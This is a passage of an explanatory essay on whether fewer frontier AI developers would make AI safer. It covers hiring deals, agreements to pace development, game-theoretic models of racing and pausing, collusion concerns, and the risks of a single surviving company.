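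Hiring deals also move people between companies, and probably helped Microsoft, Amazon and Google make faster progress. Safety researchers can move too, and a rich employer may give them more computing power than a struggling one could. But they may have less influence at a company that hired them mainly as part of a model-training team.

A company can also stop competing at the frontier and keep a financial stake in the companies that continue. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others taking the lead, although both companies still have teams working on advanced models. Both have also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. If they gave up frontier training, they would resemble Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which keep earning after they stop. But they would also profit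 from the remaining companies' progress and might encourage it.

### Agreements to slow down

Developers could also agree to slow down, which might be easier with fewer of them. In July 2026 senior staff of rival companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company had just paused training after the Hugging Face breach, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

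Amodei made a fuller case in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported it. That month, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In its model, safety research advances steadily, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of that research. Firms can race, pause, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

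Suppose full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms could. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% if both slow to the speed of safety research. If the risk from getting ahead of safety research is below 5% a year, neither firm will hold to that slower speed permanently. Between 5% and 10%, they might race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival didn't. If safety research advanced three-quarters as fast as the firms could, the two cut-offs would fall to 2.5% and 5%.

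Secrecy again makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its newest models can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, with a 12% interest rate and a 5.5% risk, pacing fails if firms can hide their progress for more than about 17 months. If the risk is 7%, pacing holds even if they can hide it for up to six and a half years, because racing is less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

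The model has only two firms, so it can't show whether five would find it harder to keep an agreement. Simple arithmetic suggests they would. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, a developer can be 90% confident that nobody else will cheat when it has one rival, but only 66% confident when it has four.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives two more reasons. In its main example, labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it lowered the accumulated risk by 0.25 percentage points. A lab acting alone would need a reduction of 5.0 points with one rival, 8.3 with two and 10.6 with three. The temptation to cheat is therefore smaller with fewer rivals, but still very large with only one. The paper also finds that when one of two labs slows down slightly, the other always slows too. With more labs, the others may speed up instead,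 unless the prize for winning is large compared with what every lab gets by surviving.

Few developers have promised to slow down alone. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that it won't slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger. But in the paper's model, when every lab must use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, the labs respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

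A small group of survivors could also agree more easily for bad reasons. The major memory makers met for three years to fix prices, and a promise to release fewer new models could serve the same purpose. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about competition law already discourages developers from working together on safety. Siegler mentions the suspicion that pacing is a way to shut out competitors or to cut spending before a stock-market listing. New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of asking for restraint in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. A developer that is losing money would benefit from a rule that lets it spend less without falling behind, though that doesn't make the rule a bad idea.

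Exits in the United States wouldn't remove Chinese competitors. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because he thought China wouldn't pause. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argues that a larger American lead would reduce the pressure to race. Exits might widen that lead if the surviving companies got more chips, or narrow it if good engineers were left unemployed or driven abroad.

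### The dangers of a lone survivor

Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number. If all the teams merged into one, it would have no domestic rival to fear. In the three-developer example, its yearly chance of catastrophe would be at most 4%, lower than for any pair of developers except the safest pair.

But a lone survivor might still not be careful enough. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, even labs that coordinate perfectly do best with a plan that has a 6% chance of catastrophe. A single lab would make the same calculation because it too would count only its own losses, although most of the people a catastrophe would hurt own no part of the company.

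Competitors can also check one another by testing each other's models, publishing evidence of dangerous behaviour and hiring researchers who object to how their employer works. If only one developer remained, those researchers would have to stay or stop working on frontier AI, and regulators could not compare its practices with another frontier developer's. Regulators might also hesitate to shut down a dangerous model if hospitals, banks and the army all depended on it, and a company that knew this would have less reason to be careful.

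If more of the economy depended on one developer, its mistakes would do more widespread damage. Suppose a hidden flaw has a 2% chance each year of disabling a company's AI systems. If three companies each serve a third of the economy and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 8 in a million, compared with a 2% chance of total failure if one company serves everybody. This comparison overstates the added risk if customers can go back to an older model, or if the three companies copied each other's methods and so might share the same flaw.

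The most serious objection is that a company controlling the only frontier AI could be extremely careful about accidents and still be dangerous because of its power. It could charge almost any price for the AI or refuse to sell it to businesses it wanted to replace. If its systems could do most research, military planning and office work, whoever controlled them might no longer need the cooperation of workers, soldiers or voters. The need for that cooperation has limited the power of governments and companies in the past. A government could take over the company to prevent this, but would then hold the same power itself.
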